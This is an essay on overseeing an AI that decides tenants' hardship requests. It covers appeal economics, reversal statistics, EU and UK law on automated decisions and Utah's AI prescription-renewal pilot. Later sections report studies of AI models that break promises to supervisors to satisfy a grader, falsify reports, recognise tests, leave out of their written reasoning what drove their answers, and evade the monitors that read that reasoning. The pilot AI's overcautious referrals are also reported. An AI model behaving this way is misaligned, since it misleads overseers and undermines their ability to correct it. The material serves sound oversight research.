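Suppose a tenant is refused an extension worth £200 to her. If the refusal was wrong, she has a 90 percent chance of winning an appeal, so appealing is worth £180 to her. If it was right, she has a 10 percent chance, and appealing is worth £20. If an appeal costs £60 in lost wages and bus fares, only tenants with a good case will appeal. If it costs £200, nobody will, and Shavell's remedy is a subsidy, such as £100 worth of free help from an adviser. If it takes one click and costs £5, everyone will appeal, and his remedy is a fee.

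A fee is a poor remedy when the people appealing are in arrears, because a tenant who can't find £50 can't appeal, however strong her case. But some remedy may become necessary, since an AI assistant can now write a persuasive appeal in a minute, which lowers *c* for everybody.

A preliminary review would be fairer. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) proposes letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper review that decides whether the case deserves one. In its example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and correcting an error is worth $250,000. A full appeal with a 25 percent chance of success isn't worth its cost, because the expected benefit is only $62,500. A preliminary review that reliably separates strong cases from weak ones yields a small net benefit. The association could similarly have an officer spend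 ten minutes on an appeal before anyone spends an hour on it.

Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models a decision-maker who would like a result other than the right one, *d*\*. The losing side appeals if the decision is off by more than the cost of appealing, so a decision-maker who can foresee this will keep the decision *d* within a range:

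*d*\* − *c* ≤ *d* ≤ *d*\* + *c*

In the basic model, the threat of an appeal is enough to discipline the decision-maker, so nobody has to appeal. Random checks can do the same, but only if somebody carries them out.

The range has two ends because two opposing parties can appeal. Shavell notes that when only one person can appeal, such as someone claiming social security, she will never appeal a decision in her favour, so the threat of appeal restrains only decisions against her. If tenants appeal whenever they get over two weeks less than they need, an AI that avoids appeals will keep within that limit but may give them far more time than they need. The association could cause this itself by training the AI to minimise successful appeals, since the surest way to do that is to grant every request.

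### Twenty mistakes out of two hundred

Suppose the AI refuses 4,000 of the 10,000 requests and 5 percent of those refusals, or 200, are wrong. If one in ten of the 200 tenants appeals, reviewers will see at most 20 of the mistakes. They will see none of the 6,000 grants. If 5 percent of those are also wrong, appeals will miss another 300 mistakes, including the one about the doorstep loan.

The other 180 tenants may have stayed silent for several reasons. A tenant may assume that an officer read her letter carefully, and so accept a refusal she would have questioned if she had known an AI made it. If the refusal says only that she "does not meet the criteria", she can't tell whether it was a mistake. Other tenants may know that their refusal was a mistake but be working two jobs or afraid of annoying their landlord.

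Many people don't know they can appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. The *Transparency Report* (2025) from Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, links awareness of this right partly to how prominently platforms display it. The Centre called bodies like itself "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

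The tenants who appeal are probably the more confident writers, so appeals may correct mistakes mainly for people who already deal well with their landlord. If tenants with poor English never appeal, they may be satisfied or have given up, and the number of appeals won't show which. Auditing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would help to tell.

When a decision wrongly favors someone, somebody else has to challenge it. The Digital Services Act allows this by also letting users dispute a platform's decision to leave content up. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, such complaints made up 39 percent of the disputes the centre could accept. Where the centre reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform in 63 percent of these cases, compared with 52 percent of cases about removed content.

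A landlord has no equivalent group to challenge its decisions. Neighbours whose repairs are waiting on unpaid rent don't know who received extra time, and telling them would breach tenants' privacy. The tenant herself is best placed to challenge the decision, but only later. The association could write to every tenant four weeks into a repayment plan to ask whether it is working. By then the tenant with the doorstep loan may have realised she can't manage £40 a week, and she could reopen a decision she had welcomed.

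### What a high reversal rate means

One large set of figures on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the national figures don't separate those decisions from the ones made by people.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those appealed.

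The reversals amount to about 9 percent of all refusals. Nobody tested the 88.5 percent that were not appealed, so we can't conclude from the appealed cases that four in five of all refusals were wrong.

You can't infer the AI's error rate from the reversal rate alone, because the reversal rate also depends on how many rightly refused tenants appeal. In the association's figures, 5 percent of the AI's refusals are wrong, and 20 wrongly refused tenants appeal. If one in twenty of the 3,800 rightly refused tenants also appeals, there are 210 appeals, and a perfect reviewer reverses fewer than 10 percent of them. If one in a hundred does, there are 58 appeals and she reverses 34 percent. If none does, she reverses them all. Shavell reports that about three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail, and points out that appellants bring too many partly because they don't pay the other side's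 costs or the court's.

Estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample. The US health department's inspector general sampled 250 refusals by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage OIG Report Finds Improper Denials*. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. By KFF's figures, insurers reversed about 6 percent of that year's refusals on appeal. Appeals therefore corrected perhaps half of the wrongful refusals, though one week at 15 insurers may not represent the whole year.

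Some reversals don't correct an error. The doctor may have left out a document the first time. The insurer may also want to avoid scrutiny, because in Medicare Advantage a refusal that it upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The last two have no automatic outside review. The inspector general has suggested that outside review leads insurers to examine their own refusals more closely, which is what Shavell's theory predicts when the first reviewer's decisions can also be reviewed.

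Appeals do provide a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each genuine reversal identifies one wrong decision, whoever chose to appeal. Let *D* be the number of decisions, *R* the number reversed, and *ε* the largest plausible share of reversals that don't really admit an error. Then:

error rate ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D*

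In their example, a platform removes a million posts, restores 47,000 on appeal, and has promised an error rate of no more than 3 percent. It could have kept that promise only if more than 36 percent of the restorations were not genuine corrections. A reversal that depends on new evidence doesn't count as a correction, because the reviewer was deciding a different question.

For the association, 20 reversals in 4,000 refusals give a minimum error rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Appeals could show that a promised error rate of 0.3 percent was false, but they could never confirm a promised rate of 1 percent. The minimum is more informative when more people appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) reports that patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of refusals for admission to skilled nursing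 facilities in June 2024, and that insurers overturned 95 percent of the refusals appealed. If most of those reversals corrected real errors, close to 17 percent of all the refusals were wrong, not counting any errors among the rest.

Platforms in the EU handle far more cases. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 percent. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of companies' own reports, gives a reversal rate of 39 percent for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate ranged from under 10 percent at YouTube to over 90 percent at the retailer SHEIN, so the services probably count different things.

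Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that eight social media platforms recorded 630 million moderation decisions in the same six months. Even if all 45.3 million complaints had concerned those eight platforms, users would have contested only about 7 percent of the decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found flaws in all eight platforms' reporting, so these figures are rough.

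Very few disputes reach an outside body, and such bodies often can't review the ones that do. Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them. In more than 7,000 others, the platform didn't supply the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults would raise the reversal rate to 88 percent, although the Centre hadn't seen the content in those cases. Its decisions took 65 days on average and don't bind the platforms.

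A 65-day appeal would outlast an eight-week extension, so the association's reviewer would need a deadline of a few days. The reviewer would also need the whole file and the power to change the decision, and the association should take no action against the tenant while the appeal is pending.

### The right to contest an automated decision

EU law gives people some right to challenge a machine's decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

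Laux reports the criticism that, because of the word "solely", an employee who merely rubber-stamps the machine's output could take a decision outside the article. European data protection authorities respond that human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture." The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data.

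Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. A private landlord's decisions about late rent may fall outside the list. The article also does not give anyone the right to have a decision changed.

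The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86 and most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed uses to as late as December 2027. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Both proposals needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so the rules now in force may differ from those originally adopted.

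The association's tenants live in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22. The Act permits most automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Hardship letters frequently mention illness, so these limits would often apply to the association.

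The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons for each moderation decision, as the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* explains. A similar duty would help tenants more than a right of appeal alone. A tenant who is told "We refused because your last plan failed in March" can reply that it was her sister's plan.

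### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

The association must also decide how readily the reviewer should overrule the AI. She can decide each case afresh or practise deferential review, reversing only clearly unreasonable decisions. English courts long practised deferential review of public bodies' decisions. In the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, a cinema challenged a council's ban on children at Sunday films. The court let the ban stand because a reasonable council could have imposed it.

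Fresh review sounds safer, but it can make decisions worse. Suppose the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewer 10 percent, independently of each other, on a question with only two answers, such as whether to grant extra time. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Among 1,000 cases:

- the AI is wrong and the reviewer right in 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 18
- the AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98

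The reviewer and the AI disagree in 116 cases, and the AI is wrong in 18 of those, or about 16 percent. If the reviewer reverses every decision she disagrees with, she corrects 18 mistakes and makes 98 new ones, raising the total number of mistakes from 20 to 100.

Under deferential review, the reviewer reverses a decision only when the mistake seems plain. If she reverses 12 of the 18 wrong decisions before her and 5 of the 98 sound ones, the total number of wrong decisions falls from 20 to 13. Deference also protects local judgment, because an unusual but defensible decision stands even when the reviewer would have made the usual one.

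This argument for deference is weaker than it looks, partly because the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. When the AI has refused and the reviewer would grant, the AI is probably right, but a wrongful refusal may leave a family without a home, while a mistaken grant costs some rent. If a wrongful refusal is more than about five and a half times as bad as a mistaken grant (98 divided by 18), reversing every disputed refusal does less harm overall. By the same reasoning, the reviewer should leave disputed grants alone.

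The calculation also treats appeals as a random selection of cases. In the example with 58 appeals, 20 concerned wrong refusals, so the AI was wrong in about a third of the cases that reached the reviewer. With the same 10 percent error rate, she would disagree with 18 of the 20 wrong refusals and about 4 of the 38 sound ones. The AI would be wrong in more than 80 percent of their disagreements, and fresh review would remove most of the mistakes. The reviewer should therefore trust herself more if tenants appeal mainly when they have a good case, and defer to the AI more if everyone appeals because it takes one click.

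The fact that someone has appealed is therefore evidence in itself. Edward Schwartz objected that Shavell's model assumes judges ignore this evidence, and Shavell replied that courts do ignore it. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that a judge who cited the appeal itself as a reason for her ruling would seem improper, and might even be committing an error. The association can respect that principle and still use the evidence by telling the reviewer how often past appeals of each type turned out to be justified, while she decides each appeal on its facts.

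Both calculations also assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, so she, like an auditor, should write down her own view before reading the AI's explanation.

### What accuracy leaves out

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on the same file may still have good reason to overrule it if the tenant brings new facts, such as that the "loan" in her letter came from her mother. The AI's 2 percent error rate measures only how well it judges the papers it had.

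An AI and a reviewer can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Both may expect a tenant to repay only half of what she owes, but disagree about whether keeping her housed is worth the loss. An error rate means little on that question because nobody can check the answer independently. Who has the authority to settle it matters more. A panel that includes elected tenants can bind the association in a way that an AI can't, however closely the AI's past decisions match what people later endorse. But the panel would be abusing that authority if it overruled the AI because its members disliked a tenant's family.

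Many people also think that an organisation owes reasons to anyone it refuses, however accurate its decisions are. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation because people need explanations to look after their own interests. A tenant who knows why the association refused her can correct a false belief, change what she does next or campaign against the policy. Without reasons, she would have no way to take part in a decision about her own home, even if the refusal was right.

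One objection to having an AI explain its decisions is that the explanation may have had little to do with the decision, and a tenant who believed it might give up a good appeal. Another is that money spent on explanations could instead pay for more accurate decisions, and most tenants would presumably prefer a correct decision without reasons to a wrong one with them.

These objections count against explanations that nobody takes responsibility for. They are weaker against a reviewer who reads the file and writes, "I would refuse this too, because your income has already returned to normal." She is giving her own justification and can answer for it, whether or not it matches the AI's reasoning. The association can therefore accept a duty to give tenants reasons without requiring that people be able to follow each step the AI took. It can give those reasons on request to people who appeal,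 and let the AI make the first decision in all 10,000 cases without writing for an examiner.

### When the AI asks for a second opinion

The AI can start a review itself, which would reach cases that no tenant would bring. It might refer the letter about the doorstep lender to an officer because it isn't sure whether to offer smaller instalments. He et al. observe that courts use appellate review to check readings of the law, while the methods developers use to train models on written principles have no comparable safeguard. Without referral, the AI's reading of a clause stands until a dissatisfied tenant challenges it.

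Referral improves decisions only where the person would do better than the AI. Suppose the AI refers 100 requests and officers get 10 of them wrong. Referral leads to 10 fewer mistakes if the AI would have got 20 wrong, but 5 more if it would have got only 5 wrong. Officers probably make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones. To test whether referral helps, the association could have the AI record a provisional answer before it refers a case, hide that answer from the officer, and later ask a panel to compare the two answers without knowing which was the AI's.

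The AI could also refer a question to management and still decide the case itself. National courts in the EU do this when they are unsure what an EU law means. They pause the case, put the question to the Court of Justice, and decide the case once they have the answer. The association's AI might ask management whether "temporary loss of income" includes a school worker's unpaid August. Management would answer once, and the answer would become a precedent that benefits 400 tenants.

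Sometimes the AI thinks the policy itself is wrong. It can apply the eight-week limit and record that it would have given ten because the tenant's new job starts in week nine. One note proves little, but if 90 of the year's 120 notes concern the same clause, management has good reason to reconsider it, and officers can review those 90 tenants' cases. The notes would partly make up for the loss of human colleagues who bend or question bad rules, without the AI having to break the rules.

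Both practices are easy to undermine. If the developer penalises the AI for mistakes but never for referrals, it may learn to refer everything that looks awkward. The association can detect this by checking whether officers almost always reach the AI's provisional answer in the cases it refers. Notes of disagreement carry a risk for the landlord, since a tenant's lawyer could use one saying that a refusal was too harsh. A manager might quietly stop the notes for that reason, so they should go to someone above the manager, and the board should ask why if they stop arriving.

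## How do the designs work together, and what can defeat them all?

Each of the five designs misses some mistakes, but they don't all miss the same ones, so an overseer can use one to catch mistakes that another misses.

The association could start by keeping refusals that might lead to eviction outside the AI's discretion. A track record is weak evidence about rare disasters, and this boundary limits how bad any single decision can be while the record builds up. Random audits cover the refusals, since the track record doesn't show whether they were right.

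If 5 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten errors. Appeals bring in more, because tenants know their own circumstances, and a successful appeal shows staff what kind of mistake to look for. If a school cook wins because the AI treated her unpaid August as a lasting loss of income, officers can check other refusals for the same mistake. They can also keep the ruling as a precedent, which makes the policy more definite for next summer.

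The designs also need the same staff time. Officers would have to read about 550 cases: 290 refusals that the payment software holds back, 60 appeals and 200 random cases. They have time for 300. At an hour each, the other 250 would take one officer nearly seven weeks. A landlord that won't pay for this may be tempted to drop the random sample, since no tenant will complain that it's missing. But only the random sample shows how often the AI is wrong in ordinary cases.

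### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has been trying a similar combination since January 2026. A chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, a task the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The pilot tests clinical judgment much more than moral judgment. Doctors have guidelines for renewing a blood-pressure drug and can measure the patient's blood pressure afterwards. The oversight problem is similar, though, because the state wants physicians to eventually stop checking every decision.

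The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to a year. The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. It checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines and refers complicated cases to a physician.

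Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5 to 10 percent of all renewals each month. Each stage begins only after the AI has proved safe in the previous one. Patients and pharmacists can call in a physician at any point, patients can complain to the state, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

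By the rule of three, a perfect record for 250 patients would put an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the rate of serious errors, and 1,250 patients would lower it to 0.24 percent. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug, so the record could provide almost no evidence about any particular drug. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a stricter plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

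Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91 percent of the time. A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two agreed with the AI.

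The 97 percent figure is generous because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the figure. Suppose a second physician had read every case and also objected to 9 percent, with both physicians objecting to the same 3 percent. At least one would then have objected to 9 + 9 − 3 = 15 percent of cases, so both would have agreed with the AI in only 85 percent. The physicians would have disagreed with each other in 12 percent of cases, and each would have disagreed with the AI in 9 percent. Those rates roughly fit a statement in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another.

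Physicians thought 31 percent of the AI's referrals were overly cautious, or about 9 percent of all requests. Doctronic can adjust the AI to approve more, but Utah is in no hurry for it to do so. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome."

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

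Doctors have objected to how the state set up the oversight. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the programme is overseen by a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and fair.

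The weakest part of the pilot is its track record. The benchmarks for its three stages include how often physicians agree with the AI, how fast it works and how satisfied patients are, but none measures patients' health. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of and review clinical outcomes once a year. But some harm would be hard to trace to a renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary by the Stanford professor Michelle Mello, points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Even if the AI got every renewal right, a patient could miss a check-up at which her doctor would have found another problem.

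### When every check misses the same thing

Utah's reviewing physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about dizziness, the first physician would see nothing wrong, and a second would see the same incomplete record. In May the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing medical records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A pharmacist who has known the patient for years may be a better check than a third physician reading the same answers.

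The cost of such shared blind spots is easy to underestimate. Suppose the association has an auditor, a second AI and an appeal reviewer examine the same decisions, and each misses 30 percent of serious errors. If they miss errors independently of one another, the share that gets past all three is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Of 100 serious errors, about three would go undetected. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 are invisible to all three checks. Each check still misses 30 in total, so it misses 10 of the 80 visible errors, or 12.5 percent. The share that gets past all three is then:

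0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

About 20 errors go undetected instead of three, even though each check is as good as before. The association couldn't discover the difference by testing each check separately.

A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help. It would reduce the undetected share from 20.2 to 20.0 percent, whereas with independent checks it would reduce it from 2.7 to 0.8 percent. The association would do better to replace the third check with a less accurate one that has different blind spots. Suppose the replacement catches only half of the visible errors, but also half of those that the other two can't see. The undetected share falls to:

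0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.125² × 0.5 ≈ 0.106

Some moral errors are invisible because the people they harm have no part in the process. When the AI grants an extension, a neighbour may wait longer for a repair. A family on the waiting list may miss out on a flat because the association can no longer afford to maintain it. Other tenants may never ask for time because they have heard that the AI turns people down. None of these people has a file for an auditor to read or a decision to appeal.

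Other errors go unnoticed because the overseers share the prejudice behind them. The association's staff may take an angry letter as a sign of bad character, and the AI may have picked up the same attitude from its training text. If so, the AI gives angry tenants less time, the auditors find its decisions defensible, and the reviewer rejects the appeals. If one of those rulings becomes a precedent, the designs together have turned a prejudice into policy. Similarly, in the Dutch benefits scandal, officials, ministers, parliament and the courts accepted the harsh reading of the law for years.

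Some harms are visible only when someone looks at many decisions together. The association could make 200 refusals that are each defensible but together leave one estate with no families with young children.

Planting mistakes in an audit would not uncover these kinds of error, since staff can't plant a mistake they wouldn't recognise as one. The association needs people with different information and sympathies. It could ask a debt adviser and a former tenant who lost her home to read 30 cases a year, and send an officer to visit 20 households chosen by lottery. These checks would probably be inconsistent and miss plenty of ordinary mistakes, but by the calculation above, they would still be worth more than another careful reader from the same office.

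### An AI that adapts to its overseers

The blind spots described so far are accidental. They become more dangerous if the AI learns what its overseers reward and aims for that, because it then has no reason to get things right where the overseers can't see.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is supposed to learn to do what its developers want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. It is hard to tell which the model has learned as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

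*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developers' by changing what a model believed about them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents had to mention both, because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume its developers wanted it too.

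Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tried this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run:

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
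| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern, as did harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out, the effect changed little over the training run. This suggests the late version had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just easier to influence with documents.

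These figures don't describe any AI that a landlord could buy. They come from one training run of an older model that hadn't had the safety training models normally get before release, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the method mostly identified the right authority in models the researchers deliberately trained to please one. It also detected a much stronger tendency to favour the grader in a model that had learned to cheat on tests.

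The 9 percent may matter as much to an overseer as the 87 percent. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version. An AI like this can behave very well while it believes good behaviour earns a high score. If the association's auditors marked the AI down for overlooking doorstep loans, it would look for such loans, but it would have no such reason to consider the neighbours, whom the auditors never think about.

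Newer models also recognise many tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research tested it before release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Good test results are less reassuring when a model recognises the test, although recognising it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in real use.

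The association could check for such a difference by taking 300 letters the AI decided last month and giving them to the same version of the model again in an obvious test. Some decisions will vary by chance. But if the AI refused 40 percent of the tenants the first time and only 30 percent in the test, the test results make it look better than it is in real use.

It could also keep one group of judges whose opinions never reach the supplier or anyone who writes the AI's instructions. Suppose the auditors' approval rises from 90 to 98 percent over two years, while approval from such a panel, made up of tenants and debt advisers, stays at 90. The AI has probably learned what the auditors like without becoming any fairer in the panel's judgment.

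An AI that aims at approval weakens every design that scores it by people's approval, including audits, appeals and much of the track record. Limits that payment software enforces still hold, because they don't depend on what the AI aims at.

### An AI that judges better than its overseers

The opposite problem arises if the AI's judgment is better than its overseers', because some of its best decisions will then look like mistakes.

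Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI and the doctor agreed on the main diagnosis in 81 percent of them. Experts reviewed the other 95 cases and judged that the AI did better in 36.1 percent, or about 34. A score based on agreement would have counted those cases against the AI. Utah's pilot uses agreement with physicians as a benchmark, so adjusting the AI to raise its score could make some of its decisions worse.

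Moral judgment is harder because experts may not be able to tell afterwards who was right. Suppose the association's AI has found in old files that tenants who get a long extension after a bereavement often stop opening letters and end up deeper in debt. It gives a newly widowed tenant three weeks instead of the eight she asked for, and asks an officer to phone her. An auditor would probably think this heartless. It could be the best decision in the sample, or the AI could have mistaken a coincidence for a pattern.

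A rule that bereaved tenants get eight weeks would prevent the decision altogether. Precedents would discourage it more gradually, because each one preserves the view staff held when they wrote it. Audits that count every disagreement as an error would also discourage it, and if the supplier trained the AI on the results, the AI would learn to stop making such decisions.

A zone of discretion permits the decision if three weeks is within the limits. Deferential review on appeal upholds it if the reviewer can see how a reasonable person might have made it. An audit can work in a similar way, accepting any decision a careful officer could defend. But the further the AI's judgment surpasses the overseers', the more of its good decisions will look indefensible to them. A track record based on what happened to tenants can show that even these decisions were good, provided the association lets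 enough of them go ahead to see the results.

Where its officers are unsure which approach is kinder, the association could do this on purpose, giving a random half of bereaved tenants the short extension with a phone call and the other half the usual eight weeks. Suppose each half has 100 tenants, and a year later 75 of the first group and 60 of the second are still in their homes and out of arrears. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The officers would have learned something from the AI that they could not have learned by overruling it. The trial would not settle how to weigh a tenant's distress against her debts, and it would be wrong to run such a trial where a bad result meant eviction.

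It is awkward to guard against both problems at once. If the AI may be playing to its auditors, there is reason to investigate every decision that nobody can explain, but if it may know better than they do, there is reason to let some of those decisions stand. An AI that has learned to please its auditors will seldom surprise them, so management should be suspicious if the auditors' disagreements with it almost disappear while tenants fare no better. The auditors will also want to know the reason whenever the AI does surprise them.

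### Reasons as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is an incomplete account of what drives the answer. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

More recent evidence supports this. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about their grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least some cases the model tried to satisfy the grader without writing about it. They also report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes,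 even where a grader appeared in neither the task nor the model's reasoning.

Written reasoning may also be getting less useful for oversight. OpenAI found that, under adversarial conditions, Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests where researchers had instructed them to. OpenAI says that keeping this reasoning open to monitoring is a core goal of its research.

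An overseer therefore can't treat an acceptable reason as proof of a sound decision, though an unacceptable one is still valuable evidence. In the promise-breaking test, the late version often stated its choice explicitly in its reasoning. If the association's AI wrote that it was choosing eight weeks because auditors rarely question that figure, staff would learn from one sentence what they might otherwise need two years of comparing panels to discover.

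Reasons can also make a decision easier to test. Suppose the AI names the fact that mattered most in each of 100 decisions. Staff can check that the fact is in the letter, then delete it and have the AI decide again. If 85 decisions change, the stated reasons usually have something to do with the decisions, but if only 15 change, they probably have little to do with them. A decision may also stay the same because it rests on two facts, either of which would have been enough, so staff should look at the unchanged cases before concluding that the AI misreported its reasons.

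An AI's stated reasons are useful only if the AI isn't rewarded for giving good ones. Højmark and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models learning to program wrote openly that they intended to cheat. The title of that research refers to "the risks of promoting obfuscation", because a model that loses marks for admitting something may stop admitting it but keep doing it. The association should therefore ask the AI for its reasons but keep them out of the AI's score.

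Some parts of a hardship decision divide into steps that anyone can check, such as how much the tenant owes, whether she completed her last plan and whether the extension is within the limit. The association can insist on seeing those steps, because this still leaves the AI free to weigh the rest of the letter. It can also ask the AI to explain that weighing, and accept that the AI may not be able to explain it fully.

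Even a partial explanation could help people catch up with an AI that sees more than they do. Once the syphilis physician and his colleagues had identified the eye tremor, other doctors could look for it too. Likewise, if the AI can point to the letters that bereaved tenants left unopened, officers can check the old files themselves and start phoning such tenants sooner.
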